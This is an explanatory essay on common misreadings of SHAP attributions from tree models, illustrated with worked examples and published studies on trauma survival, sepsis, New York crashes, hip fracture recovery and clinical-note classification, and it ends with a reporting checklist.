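Someone reading a SHAP plot often has one case to deal with, such as a newly arrived patient or a machine that has just failed. The plot shows only how much each feature value moved the model's output up or down from the average prediction for the comparison data, though published readings often claim more.

### Four trauma patients

Tsiklidis, Sims and colleagues (2020), in *Using the National Trauma Data Bank (NTDB) and machine learning*, trained a gradient boosting model to predict whether injured patients survive. They used 799,233 American patient records and eight features available on arrival: age, gender, blood pressure, heart rate, breathing rate, temperature, oxygen saturation and the Glasgow Coma Score, which runs from 3 (deeply unconscious) to 15 (fully alert). They then explained four correct predictions:

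| Patient | In the patient's favour | Against the patient | Predicted and actual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fully alert, fairly normal heart and breathing rates | Low blood pressure, age | Died |
| B | Youth, alertness | Slightly fast heart rate and breathing | Survived |
| C | Youth, alertness | Blood pressure of 60 mmHg, fast breathing | Died |
| D | None named | Age, oxygen saturation | Died |

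The study's wording shifts from the model to the patient. For patient A, low blood pressure and age are "the reason the model predicted" death, which SHAP values can support. For patient D, age and oxygen saturation are "the reason she was high-risk", a claim about the woman herself. For patient C, the blood pressure is a "red flag" that should lead the trauma team to prioritize this patient. That is sensible advice, but doctors have much better grounds for it than a SHAP value. The discussion also says the values can help evaluate "how actions taken to alter these variables may affect patient survival probability", which SHAP values can't do.

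### Treating an attribution as a cause

Low blood pressure after an injury is often a sign of blood loss. A drug that narrows the blood vessels can raise the pressure without stopping the bleeding. The model learned that patients who arrive with low blood pressure die more often, but its attribution for blood pressure would be the same whether the low pressure causes these deaths or is only a sign of the bleeding that causes them.

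The mistake can be dangerous when the feature is a treatment. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in cardiac surgery, reports that researchers have used SHAP to identify the main contributors to predicted death and kidney injury, including the need for transfusion and time on a ventilator. Surgeons give more blood to patients who bleed more, so a transfusion can raise the predicted risk even if it saves the patient's life. The review states that such explanations do not describe causal mechanisms.

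Wang, Song and Wang (2026) are less careful in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, where they write that SHAP identifies "modifiable" targets during surgery. A doctor can modify many of the features in these models, but it takes a trial or a careful causal analysis to show whether doing so helps the patient.

### Treating an attribution as the effect of a change

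An attribution does not show how much the model's prediction would change if the feature changed. *Machine Learning-Augmented Triage for Sepsis* explains a predicted mortality of 0.84 for one intensive-care patient. The ratio of C-reactive protein (a marker of inflammation) to albumin (a blood protein) has a SHAP value of +0.31. A normal ratio would not necessarily bring the prediction down to 0.53 (0.84 minus 0.31), because SHAP measures the +0.31 from the average prediction, not from this patient's prediction with a normal ratio. The only way to find that prediction is to change the ratio and rerun the model.

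Comparing two patients' SHAP values doesn't reliably show how the prediction for one of them would change if a feature changed. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical doctor whose 43-year-old patient has a SHAP value of −0.22 for age in a model of heart disease. A 53-year-old has a value of zero, so the doctor concludes that the model would give the first patient a higher risk at 53. The paper gives a real counterexample in which the age attributions of similar patients rise with age, but the patient's own prediction falls as the age entry increases.

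A small invented model shows how this can happen. It uses age group and whether exercise brings on chest pain (angina). The four combinations are equally common, so the baseline is 0.25.

| Age group | Angina | Predicted risk | Age's SHAP value | Angina's SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | No | 0.14 | −0.03 | −0.08 |
| Older | No | 0.10 | +0.03 | −0.18 |
| Younger | Yes | 0.20 | −0.13 | +0.08 |
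| Older | Yes | 0.56 | +0.13 | +0.18 |

For a patient without angina, moving from the younger group to the older one raises age's attribution from −0.03 to +0.03 but lowers the predicted risk from 0.14 to 0.10. The attribution for having no angina also changes, from −0.08 to −0.18, because the absence of angina lowers the predicted risk more in an older patient. A plot of age's attributions doesn't show that change.

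The inference is safe if the model is additive, meaning that its output is a sum of separate effects, one per feature. Each SHAP value then depends only on its own feature. Few tree models are additive overall, but some are nearly so among similar cases. Günther and colleagues prove that if the SHAP values of each feature vary little among cases with the same value of that feature, then some additive model *g* is close to the real model *f* in that region:

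$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f-g)^2\bigr]\le d^2\varepsilon$$

Here *d* is the number of features and ε is an upper limit on that leftover variance, averaged over the region. The guarantee is weak when there are many features. With eight features and a leftover standard deviation of one percentage point, ε is 0.0001 and the bound still allows a typical error of eight percentage points.

The paper also proposes a check that takes the 50 cases most similar to the patient, changes the age of each across the local range, and draws the largest and smallest resulting changes in prediction as an envelope around the SHAP plot. If the envelope is narrow, the plot roughly shows how the predictions respond to age, but if it is wide, the doctor shouldn't use the plot for what-if questions.

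Rerunning the model with one entry changed still shows only how the model responds. In a real patient, other features would change too. Tsiklidis and colleagues note, for example, that the heart speeds up when blood pressure falls, so a patient whose pressure recovers will usually have a different heart rate.

### Treating an attribution as confidence or proof

A long bar can be based on very little evidence. In the 300-patient hospital, for example, the drug would get a SHAP value of +0.90 if all three patients taking it had the event. A reader can judge how reliable a bar is only by counting the cases behind it and checking how much it changes when the model is retrained.

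The prediction itself can also look more certain than it is. Death was rare in the trauma records, with 20,930 deaths and 778,303 survivors, so Tsiklidis and colleagues trained the model on equal numbers of each. This makes every patient look much closer to death. If the model is well calibrated on its balanced training set, its log-odds of survival are too low by the logarithm of 778,303 / 20,930, or about 3.6:

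| Log-odds of survival in the plot | Survival probability it implies | Probability after correction |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 73% | 99% |
| 0 | 50% | 97% |
| −1 | 27% | 93% |

The study labels everyone below zero "deceased", but by this estimate a patient just below zero has a 97% chance of survival. The balancing also shifts the baseline. If the comparison data were the training cases, a SHAP value of zero for blood pressure means no change from the average for a group in which half the patients died.

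The study's AUC of 0.924 doesn't make the individual labels reliable either. It means the model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died 92.4% of the time, although the paper also describes it as accuracy in predicting a patient's outcome. If the model labeled 85% of each group correctly, which is typical for such an AUC, it would label about 18,000 patients who died and 117,000 who survived as "deceased". Roughly 87% of the patients with that label would have survived.

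An explanation can't show which of those labels are wrong, because the attributions account for a wrong prediction as fully as for a right one. Tsiklidis and colleagues also plotted eight wrong predictions, four false positives and four false negatives. Those plots have the same kind of coloured bars as the plots of correct predictions, and their attributions also add up exactly to the model's output.

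One feature dominated each of the eight wrong predictions, whereas several features combined in the four correct ones. A single dominant feature would be a useful warning sign if this pattern held up, but twelve selected cases can't establish that. The coma score is one of the strongest features in the model, so it probably dominates many correct predictions too. To check the pattern, someone would have to count how often a single feature dominates right and wrong predictions among all 763,653 test patients.

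A plausible explanation is weak evidence that a prediction is correct, because a model can rely on medically sensible features and still be wrong about the patient. Yet in interviews for *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, many heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff liked SHAP because it agreed with their experience. One said of the top feature, "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance."

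### Credit from branches the case never reached

TreeSHAP can also credit a feature that the trees never checked for the case being explained. Take an invented tree that splits first on consciousness, then on blood pressure for conscious patients and on oxygen for unconscious ones:

| Leaf | Training cases | Predicted risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious, normal blood pressure | 600 | 0.02 |
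| Conscious, low blood pressure | 200 | 0.10 |
| Unconscious, normal oxygen | 100 | 0.30 |
| Unconscious, low oxygen | 100 | 0.70 |

A conscious patient arrives with normal blood pressure but low oxygen. The tree predicts 0.02, compared with a baseline of 0.132, without using the oxygen reading.

TreeSHAP nevertheless gives oxygen +0.02. If oxygen becomes known before consciousness, the unconscious branch still has a weight of 20%. Learning that oxygen is low raises that branch's average from 0.50 to 0.70, which adds 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04 to the overall average. If oxygen becomes known after consciousness, it adds nothing. The mean of 0.04 and 0 is +0.02, and both variants of TreeSHAP give this value when the training cases are the comparison data.

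The model would predict 0.02 even with a normal oxygen reading, so the low reading didn't change the prediction. A doctor who sees the positive bar will probably conclude that it did, and so miss a possible flaw in the model.

Campbell, Roder and colleagues (2021), in *Exact Shapley Values for Local and Model-True Explanations of Decision Tree Ensembles*, propose an alternative called Eject. It assigns a prediction to every internal node of the tree as well as to the leaves. To find the prediction when only some features are known, Eject follows the case's own path, stops at the first split on an unknown feature and uses that node's value. It never enters a branch that the case would not reach, so a feature off the path always gets zero. For the conscious patient, the path-dependent and Eject values are:

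| Feature | Path-dependent TreeSHAP | Eject |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious | −0.114 | −0.102 |
| Normal blood pressure | −0.018 | −0.010 |
| Low oxygen | +0.020 | 0 |
| Total | −0.112 | −0.112 |

Campbell and colleagues tested how much this matters with random forests on simulated data. Each of four datasets had 200 pure noise features and 200 informative features, whose averages differed between two groups of cases by 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 standard deviation, depending on the dataset. The forests were trained on 120 cases from each group and classified 80% of new cases correctly in the hardest dataset and all of them in the other three. TreeSHAP gave nonzero values to features that played no part in a case's own prediction, while Eject always gave such features exactly zero. The TreeSHAP values could be large for informative features and were smaller for noise features.

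The researchers suspect that the pattern comes from averaging over the whole tree. An informative feature tends to have a similar effect wherever the tree uses it, so its contributions add up. The effects of a noise feature vary from branch to branch and partly cancel. TreeSHAP therefore gives a better picture of which features carry information in the data, which the paper calls being more true to the data. Eject is more true to the model, because it shows how much a noise feature affected this particular prediction. (Many authors already call interventional SHAP "true to the model", since it gives zero to features the model never uses anywhere. Campbell and colleagues apply a stricter standard to each case.)

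Choosing between TreeSHAP and Eject can change the explanation a patient is given. In a breast cancer model based on 12,770 gene measurements, TreeSHAP identified one gene as the main driver of a patient's prediction, while Eject gave that gene a very small value. Eject gave two other genes large values, while TreeSHAP gave them moderate values of the opposite sign. In a mortality model trained on 500 people, though, TreeSHAP showed clearer trends across the 659 validation cases, so Eject is less useful for describing a whole group.

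Eject also has a weakness, which is that its values depend on how the tree is arranged. A tree that splits on oxygen first could make the same predictions as this one, but oxygen would then be on every patient's path and usually get some credit. The +0.02 from TreeSHAP still has some meaning, since low oxygen would matter to the model if the patient lost consciousness. Most readers need only keep TreeSHAP and check which features lie on the case's path in each tree. If a feature is on none of those paths, changing it alone can't alter the prediction, and the explanation should include a note of this next to the feature's bar.

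### When the case is unlike the training data

If a nurse types a blood pressure of 6 instead of 60, the trees put the patient in the leaves for the lowest blood pressures, and the SHAP plot looks the same as it would for a genuine low reading. The explanation also looks normal for a patient whose readings are correct but never occurred together in training.

Missing data can cause the same trouble. In the trauma records, 181,821 of the 799,233 patients lacked one or two values, and the researchers filled the gaps with estimates. An estimated oxygen saturation gets the same kind of bar as a measured one. Before reading the bars, it helps to check that the inputs are real measurements in the right units, and then to count how many training cases resemble this one.

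### One patient and the group

Across all trauma patients, the coma score, age and blood pressure had the most influence on the model's predictions, while oxygen saturation had a smaller effect. Yet oxygen saturation was one of the two main warning signs for patient D. A doctor who applied the overall ranking to her might have ignored it. Her plot also doesn't show that oxygen saturation is a leading predictor for trauma patients in general.

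Even very similar patients can have different explanations. Günther and colleagues plotted age attributions for one patient and the 50 most similar ones. Among those of the same or nearly the same age, some had positive values and others negative. An analyst who makes a statement about "patients like this one" therefore needs to report the attributions of several such patients and explain how they were chosen.

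### Do explanations help people catch wrong predictions?

Clinicians can learn to read the bars. Watson and colleagues, in *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values* (2026), tested 15 nurses and 15 other health care providers on eight readings each. The participants interpreted the SHAP values correctly in 235 of 240 readings, and all 30 preferred the display with SHAP values. But the study did not measure whether they noticed when the tool was wrong.

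Some studies measure how readily people accept a model's advice, which is a poor measure of an explanation's usefulness because greater acceptance is harmful when the advice is wrong. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), 63 surgeons and physicians made decisions about blood products before and after seeing a system's advice. They accepted the advice more readily when it came with a clinical explanation than when it came alone or with only SHAP values.

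For *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) had ten clinicians each review ten real COVID-19 cases in which models had predicted whether the patient needed hospital care. They deliberately included five wrong predictions in each set of ten, and the clinicians knew that some would be wrong. The clinicians saw SHAP values and two other kinds of explanation, and on average agreed with 86% of the predictions. Even if they accepted every correct prediction, they must have accepted at least 72% of the wrong ones.

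That result can't show that SHAP caused the agreement, because no group worked without explanations and everyone saw all three kinds of explanation. The wrong predictions always came last and seem to have been harder cases. A prediction also counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital did during the pandemic, and the hospital may not always have made the best decision.

The best comparison comes from fraud detection and other risk decisions. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. Each participant reviewed cases in random order and with the same screen layout, some with no explanation and others with one of eight versions of Shapley values.

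No version of the explanation reliably improved accuracy. For the version that matches the interventional calculation, the odds of a correct decision were 0.76 times those without an explanation, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.53 to 1.09, which is consistent with a small benefit or a considerable harm. Three other versions raised the odds of reporting higher confidence by 49% to 58%. The interventional version raised them by only 11%, which could easily be due to chance, although the paper's abstract says explanations "consistently" increased confidence. Participants were much less accurate when the model's score was far off, whichever explanation they saw. Half of the models were logistic regressions rather than trees, and a neural network approximated the Shapley values, so the results may not apply exactly to TreeSHAP.

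Research on other kinds of explanation supports the same conclusion. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons reached 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% when the system also highlighted parts of the image. When the highlighting led them to change a decision, the change was for the worse 31% of the time. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians in which explanations did not help them recognise a biased model.

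Fredriksdotter, Kuratomi Hernandez and Quintero found that, among less experienced clinicians, an interactive explanation display was associated with less scepticism when scepticism was justified. Overall accuracy did not reveal this because most of the predictions were correct. A useful trial would randomly show the prediction with or without SHAP values, include known errors, and report separately how often people reject wrong and right predictions. Wang and colleagues found no prospective trial in anaesthesia that compared patient outcomes for AI with and without explanations.

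Until such evidence exists, SHAP values shouldn't count as a safeguard against wrong predictions. A simple precaution is to have the doctor or operator record a judgement before seeing the model's output.

### Wording for one case

Günther and colleagues argue that the people who provide an explanation should state what readers can and can't conclude from it. For patient C, a careful version would be:

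> "The model gave this patient a low survival score. Relative to the average score in the comparison data, the blood pressure of 60 mmHg and fast breathing lowered the score, while youth and alertness raised it. The model was trained on equal numbers of deaths and survivors, so the score is not the patient's actual chance of survival. The explanation does not show how treatment would change the outcome."

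When counts and a rerun are available, the explanation can say more. For the invented patient over 70 who takes the rare drug:

The model predicts a 62% risk of the event for this patient, compared with an average of 10% for the 20,000 patients in the comparison data. The SHAP values attribute 49.5 percentage points of the difference to the drug and 2.5 to age. In the training data, 62 of the 100 patients over 70 who took the drug had the event. Changing only the drug entry lowers the model's prediction to 12%, but this does not show what would happen if the patient stopped taking the drug.

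The sentence with the counts gives the reader a reason to take the prediction seriously, which the attributions alone don't. If the counts are small, they belong at the start. In the hospital with 300 patients, where two of the three patients on the drug had the event, the explanation could begin, "Only three patients in the training data took this drug, so the model's estimate of its effect is very uncertain."

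## The checks applied to three published safety studies

Readers of a published study usually get a ranking of features and a few performance figures, and rarely the model or the data. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of models for intensive-care patients with sepsis, found explanations in 64 studies, mostly feature rankings for the whole group of patients. But a paper often contains enough numbers to run several of the checks by hand.

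### Crashes in New York City

In *RaX-Crash*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) used New York City police records to train models to classify crashes as no injury, injury or fatal. According to NYPD's *Motor Vehicle Collisions*, officers must file a report when a crash injures or kills someone or causes at least $1,000 of damage. The researchers trained on 20,000 crashes and tested on the next 5,000, ending in October 2025. Fewer than 0.5% of the crashes were fatal.

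The main model was an XGBoost classifier with 400 trees, up to eight levels deep, and extra weight on the rarer classes. It classified 78.3% of the test crashes correctly but identified only 7.7% of the fatal ones. Without the extra weight, the model classified 79.0% of the crashes correctly and identified none of the fatal ones.

The researchers don't give the number of fatal crashes in the test set, but the recall figures suggest there were 26. Fatal recall was 3.85% for a random forest and 7.69% for XGBoost, which fits one and two crashes correctly identified out of 26. A standard 95% confidence interval for two out of 26 runs from about 1% to 25%. They also report that duplicating fatal cases raised fatal recall by two to four percentage points and that a different loss function raised it by five, but if there were 26 fatal crashes, each of those gains is about one crash.

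Even the figure of 26 is puzzling. NYC DOT's *Traffic Deaths Reach All-time Low* (2026), a press release from the city's transport department, reports 205 traffic deaths in 2025. At the paper's figure of over 100,000 crashes a year, 5,000 crashes should include about ten fatal ones. The paper also lists over ten million crashes in the crash table since April 2016, roughly ten times what 100,000 a year would produce. A table of cases and deaths would have let readers resolve these discrepancies.

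The researchers ran TreeSHAP on the test crashes and averaged the absolute values over all of them. The number of people involved had the highest average (1.165), followed by the share of occupants ejected (1.110) and the hour of day (1.037). The share of pedestrians ranked tenth (0.502). The researchers had asked what drives predictions of "severe and fatal injury outcomes", and concluded that human vulnerability, timing and location dominate.

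Readers can learn very little about fatal crashes from this ranking, because non-fatal ones make up 99.5% of the average. If a feature had nonzero SHAP values only in the 26 fatal crashes, those values would have to average 0.502 × 5,000 / 26, or about 97, to match the tenth-placed feature. The top feature in the table averages little more than 1. Pedestrians made up 111 of the 205 people killed in 2025, so a planner would be badly mistaken to conclude from tenth place that pedestrians matter little for deaths.

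It is also unclear which class the ranking describes. With three classes, XGBoost calculates three raw scores for each crash and converts them into probabilities. SHAP returns three values per feature, one for each score, but the paper gives only one number per feature and doesn't explain how the researchers chose or combined the three values. Only the differences between the scores affect the probabilities, so if a late hour raised all three scores by 1, it would have an attribution of about +1 for every class but wouldn't change any predicted probability.

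The number of people involved may be the top feature partly because the researchers counted a crash as an injury crash if at least one person was hurt. If each person had an independent 20% chance of injury, a crash involving two people would have a 36% chance of at least one injury, and a crash involving five would have a 67% chance. The number of people would then be a strong predictor even though each person's risk was the same.

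The model may also have overfitted. If the 0.5% limit held in the training data, there were fewer than 100 fatal crashes there, and the usual weighting formula would give each one a weight of at least 67. If the researchers left XGBoost's minimum weight at its default of 1, a single fatal crash could get its own leaf. A model with balanced weights that had learned a real but modest pattern would normally label too many crashes as fatal. This model missed nearly all the fatal crashes, which suggests that it memorised individual training crashes. Its recall for fatal crashes in the training data would help settle this, but the paper doesn't report it.

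Longitude, latitude and ZIP code all ranked in the top ten, and deep trees can use exact coordinates to isolate single crashes. The researchers sensibly tested the model on later crashes and computed the attributions on those same crashes, but they did not report retraining it to see whether the ranking held. They also list the "distribution of injury outcomes" among the inputs, although injuries and deaths define the classes. A model given the share of people killed would have identified nearly every fatal crash, so that column probably wasn't in the final model, but a full list of inputs would confirm this.

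A separate ranking for each injury class is more informative than a pooled one. In *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) produced such rankings for 1,477 crashes of automated vehicles, using a neural network instead of trees. The other party's movement ranked first for crashes with no injury and for those with a minor injury, while the posted speed limit ranked first for moderate or worse injuries. The attributions for this last class were much smaller than for the other two, so a pooled average would mostly have reflected the milder classes.

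The predicted probability of a moderate or worse injury rose from about 1.0% at speed limits up to 35 mph to 2.7% at 50 mph or more, but the model didn't correctly label any crash in that injury class. The researchers state this alongside the probability curves.

### Recovery after hip fracture surgery

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning Models for Predicting Functional and Pain Recovery*, had far fewer cases but checked their attributions much more thoroughly. They studied 88 patients in rehabilitation at a hospital in Taiwan after surgery for a hip fracture caused by fragile bones. The models used 21 features, mostly existing illnesses and blood tests, to predict whether each patient would improve by a set amount before discharge. Forty-six patients improved by that amount in daily living, 23 in hip function, and 57 in pain.

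The researchers split the patients into five groups, trained on four, and used TreeSHAP to explain the predictions for the fifth, rotating until every group had been held out. They repeated this with ten different splits, which gave 50 random forests and 50 XGBoost models for each outcome. They then averaged each patient's SHAP values over the ten models trained without that patient. They also recorded each feature's rank in every model and how often it made the top five.

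Computing SHAP values on held-out patients avoids explaining predictions for outcomes the model has memorised. The rank audit guards against a ranking that depends on how the patients happened to be split.

The audit also exposed a disagreement between the two algorithms. For daily living, platelet count was in the top five in 90% of the XGBoost models but only 32% of the forests. The paper's table of patient characteristics helps to judge which is more believable:

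| Feature | Mean, improved | Mean, not improved | Forest rank | XGBoost rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood urea nitrogen (mg/dL) | 17.9 | 25.0 | 1 | 5 |
| Age (years) | 74.9 | 80.7 | 2 | 3 |
| Haemoglobin (g/dL) | 11.05 | 11.35 | 3 | 1 |
| Sodium (mEq/L) | 137.1 | 135.6 | 4 | 4 |
| Platelets (thousands/μL) | 221 | 219 | 5 | 2 |

XGBoost's top two features barely differ between the groups. Haemoglobin is even slightly lower in the group that recovered better, although its SHAP values link higher levels to better recovery. This doesn't prove a mistake, because averages can hide a real effect that appears only above some level or in combination with another feature. Chen and colleagues suggest that XGBoost and the forests treat correlated features differently. Overfitting is at least as plausible, because XGBoost ran on its default settings with about 70 training patients, while the forests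 required at least five patients per leaf, and blood counts have many distinct values to split on. The study doesn't test either explanation.

The 50 models are not independent confirmations, because their training sets overlap. Two training sets from the same division share 75% of their patients, and two from different divisions share about 80% on average. A chance pattern among the 88 patients can therefore recur in most of the models. The researchers corrected for this overlap when they compared the models' accuracy, but not when they audited the ranks.

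A ranking can also be stable when the model hardly predicts anything. For pain, the AUC was 0.57 for the forests and 0.53 for XGBoost, barely better than guessing. The researchers still describe bone density, platelets, sodium and age as "robust correlates of pain reduction". The stable ranks show that the models kept using these features, but with AUCs this low, there is little reason to think the features predict pain relief.

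They also read clinical thresholds from the points where the SHAP values change sign. Those points lie close to the average patient:

| Feature | Reported threshold | Average in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Age (years) | 78–80 | 77.7 |
| Blood urea nitrogen (mg/dL) | 20 | 21.3 |
| Haemoglobin (g/dL) | 11 | 11.2 |
| Sodium (mEq/L) | 135 | 136.4 |
| Liver enzyme ALT (U/L) | 15–20 | 18.9 |
| Bone density (T-score) | −3.0 | −3.01 |
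| Platelets (thousands/μL) | 190–200 | 220 |

SHAP values are measured from an average baseline, so if a feature's effect rises or falls steadily, its SHAP value crosses zero near a typical value of that feature, whether or not anything changes in the body there. In a group of older patients, the age threshold would be higher even if age had the same effect. The paper calls the haemoglobin and urea nitrogen cut-offs "vital physiological thresholds", but the plots can't establish that they are.

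The study provides even less evidence about rare types of patient. Three patients had genitourinary disease, four had cancer and four had kidney disease. Each leaf in the forests needed at least five different patients, not counting repeated copies in a bootstrap sample, so no tree could split on these conditions. Their attributions were therefore zero for every patient in all 50 forests, and they would appear consistently unimportant in a rank audit. Two other conditions had six patients each, and only about one tree in nine would have included five or more of them.

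Three of the four patients with kidney disease reached the target for hip function, compared with 20 of the other 84. Four patients are too few to support a conclusion, but the SHAP value of zero for kidney disease isn't evidence against a link. XGBoost's default settings might have allowed some splits on kidney disease, but with only about three such patients in each training set, any attribution would have been fragile.

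Counts also help interpret surprising results. Heart disease had positive SHAP values for recovery of hip function and ranked in the top five in up to 88% of the forests. Ten of the 16 patients with heart disease reached the target, compared with 13 of the other 72. That gap is too large to dismiss easily as chance, but it doesn't show that heart disease helps. Chen and colleagues suggest that closer monitoring or medication might explain it, acknowledge that the small sample could be responsible, and call all their associations exploratory rather than causal.

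### Clinical notes and a knee injury

Stress-related mucosal disease is damage to the stomach lining caused by serious illness. A Chinese guideline lists 14 reasons for giving acid-suppressing drugs to prevent it, including long mechanical ventilation, severe burns and surgery lasting more than three hours. *Machine Learning–Based Detection of Prophylactic Indication Mentions for Stress-Related Mucosal Disease* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier built to find hospital notes that mention at least one of these reasons. The dataset had 3,695 notes from 66 patients on general wards, and two pharmacists marked 407 of the notes as positive.

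The best model used CatBoost, with a feature for each word or pair of neighbouring words. The researchers kept each patient's notes in the same data split and built the vocabulary from the training notes alone. The test set had 571 notes from ten patients, and 68 of those notes were positive. The model identified 52 of the positive notes, with 23 false positives. A set of keyword rules based on the guideline identified 32, with 24 false positives.

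When scored by patient, the model did no better than a rule that flagged everyone. It flagged all ten test patients, of whom eight had at least one positive note, for an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.889. Jiang and colleagues report this failure and warn that two negative patients can't support a reliable estimate.

The researchers computed TreeSHAP values in log-odds for the test notes, then compared the ten terms with the largest average values to the guideline. "Anticoagulation" and "trauma" matched it directly. Most of the others, such as "fracture", "bleeding" and "infection", matched only loosely. "Meniscus injury", damage to the cartilage in the knee, stood out because it is usually minor and the guideline specifies severe trauma. The researchers labelled the term a possible artifact and concluded that the model was relying on words that happen to occur together.

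SHAP is well suited to finding this kind of problem. The model's accuracy didn't reveal it, but a pharmacist could see it from a list of ten terms. Misleading terms are harder to catch when they look plausible. "Postoperative" looks sensible, for example, but the researchers found it in notes after minor operations that didn't meet the three-hour rule.

A term needed to appear in only two training notes to become a feature, and the average patient had 56 notes. "Meniscus injury" could therefore have come from one or two patients whose notes repeated it many times. The researchers don't say how many patients had each term. To confirm the artifact, they could also have deleted the term from the affected notes and rerun the model, then masked it in the training notes and retrained.

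The same two steps would help with individual errors. The model gave a probability of 0.990 to a note about a suspected small bleed around the brain, which the pharmacists had marked as negative. The researchers think the word "bleeding" was responsible, but they don't show the note's own SHAP values or the prediction without that word. The label may be debatable, since the guideline includes cerebrovascular accidents (strokes), and some bleeds around the brain count as strokes.

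The list of top terms is much less useful for deciding what doesn't matter. The ten terms relate to only six of the guideline's 14 items. Mechanical ventilation, burns, shock, kidney failure and liver disease are among the items with no term in the top ten, yet each makes a note positive by definition. In most studies nobody knows whether a low-ranked feature is irrelevant, but here it can be checked against the labelling rules. General wards probably have few patients on ventilators or in shock, which would be enough to keep those terms out of the top ten.

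The model can also miss a reason that no term expresses. One note recorded an operation from 13:00 to 18:00, which meets the three-hour rule, but the model gave the note a probability of only 0.040 because its features can't represent the difference between two times. The keyword rules calculated the difference and flagged the note. Ranking the model's features could not have shown that this one was missing.

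### What to report

As Günther and colleagues point out, the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to give users the information they need to interpret the output, from December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. For a study that uses SHAP values from tree models, six items cover most of what a reader needs:

1. **Calculation and background data.** Name the TreeSHAP variant, the background data, the class explained, the scale and the software versions. None of the three main texts describes the background data. Chen and colleagues also list importances of 0.038 for a forest and 1.243 for XGBoost side by side without giving units. With default settings, the first would be in probability and the second in log-odds.

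2. **Cases explained.** State whether the model was trained on them. All three studies explained held-out cases. *Screening Signals of Reference-Defined Metabolic Syndrome Using HbA1c and LDL Cholesterol* does this in one sentence that names the TreeExplainer software, the held-out test set and the output scale.

3. **Cases and events.** Give both counts for every rare feature value, and count patients as well as notes or visits. The number of features and models tried belongs here too. *Predicting complications after hepatectomy for hepatocellular carcinoma*, a review of models for complications after liver surgery, warns that small event counts combined with many candidate predictors and settings can lead researchers to fit chance patterns. Chen and colleagues had 21 features and only 23 patients who reached the hip-function target.

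4. **Stability.** Report the range of values and ranks over retrained models, and how much their training data overlap. Hwang and colleagues argue against presenting a single SHAP run as the explanation. Jiang and colleagues had already trained models on 25 different splits to test accuracy, so they could have checked the ranking of terms at little extra cost.

5. **Performance in the rare group.** Give the numbers found, missed and falsely flagged next to the SHAP plot. For the New York study by Zhu and colleagues, that would mean "2 of 26 fatal crashes found" if the inferred count is right, plus the number of false alarms, which the paper omits.

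6. **Low-ranked features.** Say what the low rank refers to and whether the model could have learned an effect. For the fracture study, a suitable sentence would be: "Four patients had kidney disease, too few for the forest to split on, so its attribution of zero is not evidence that kidney disease is unrelated to recovery."
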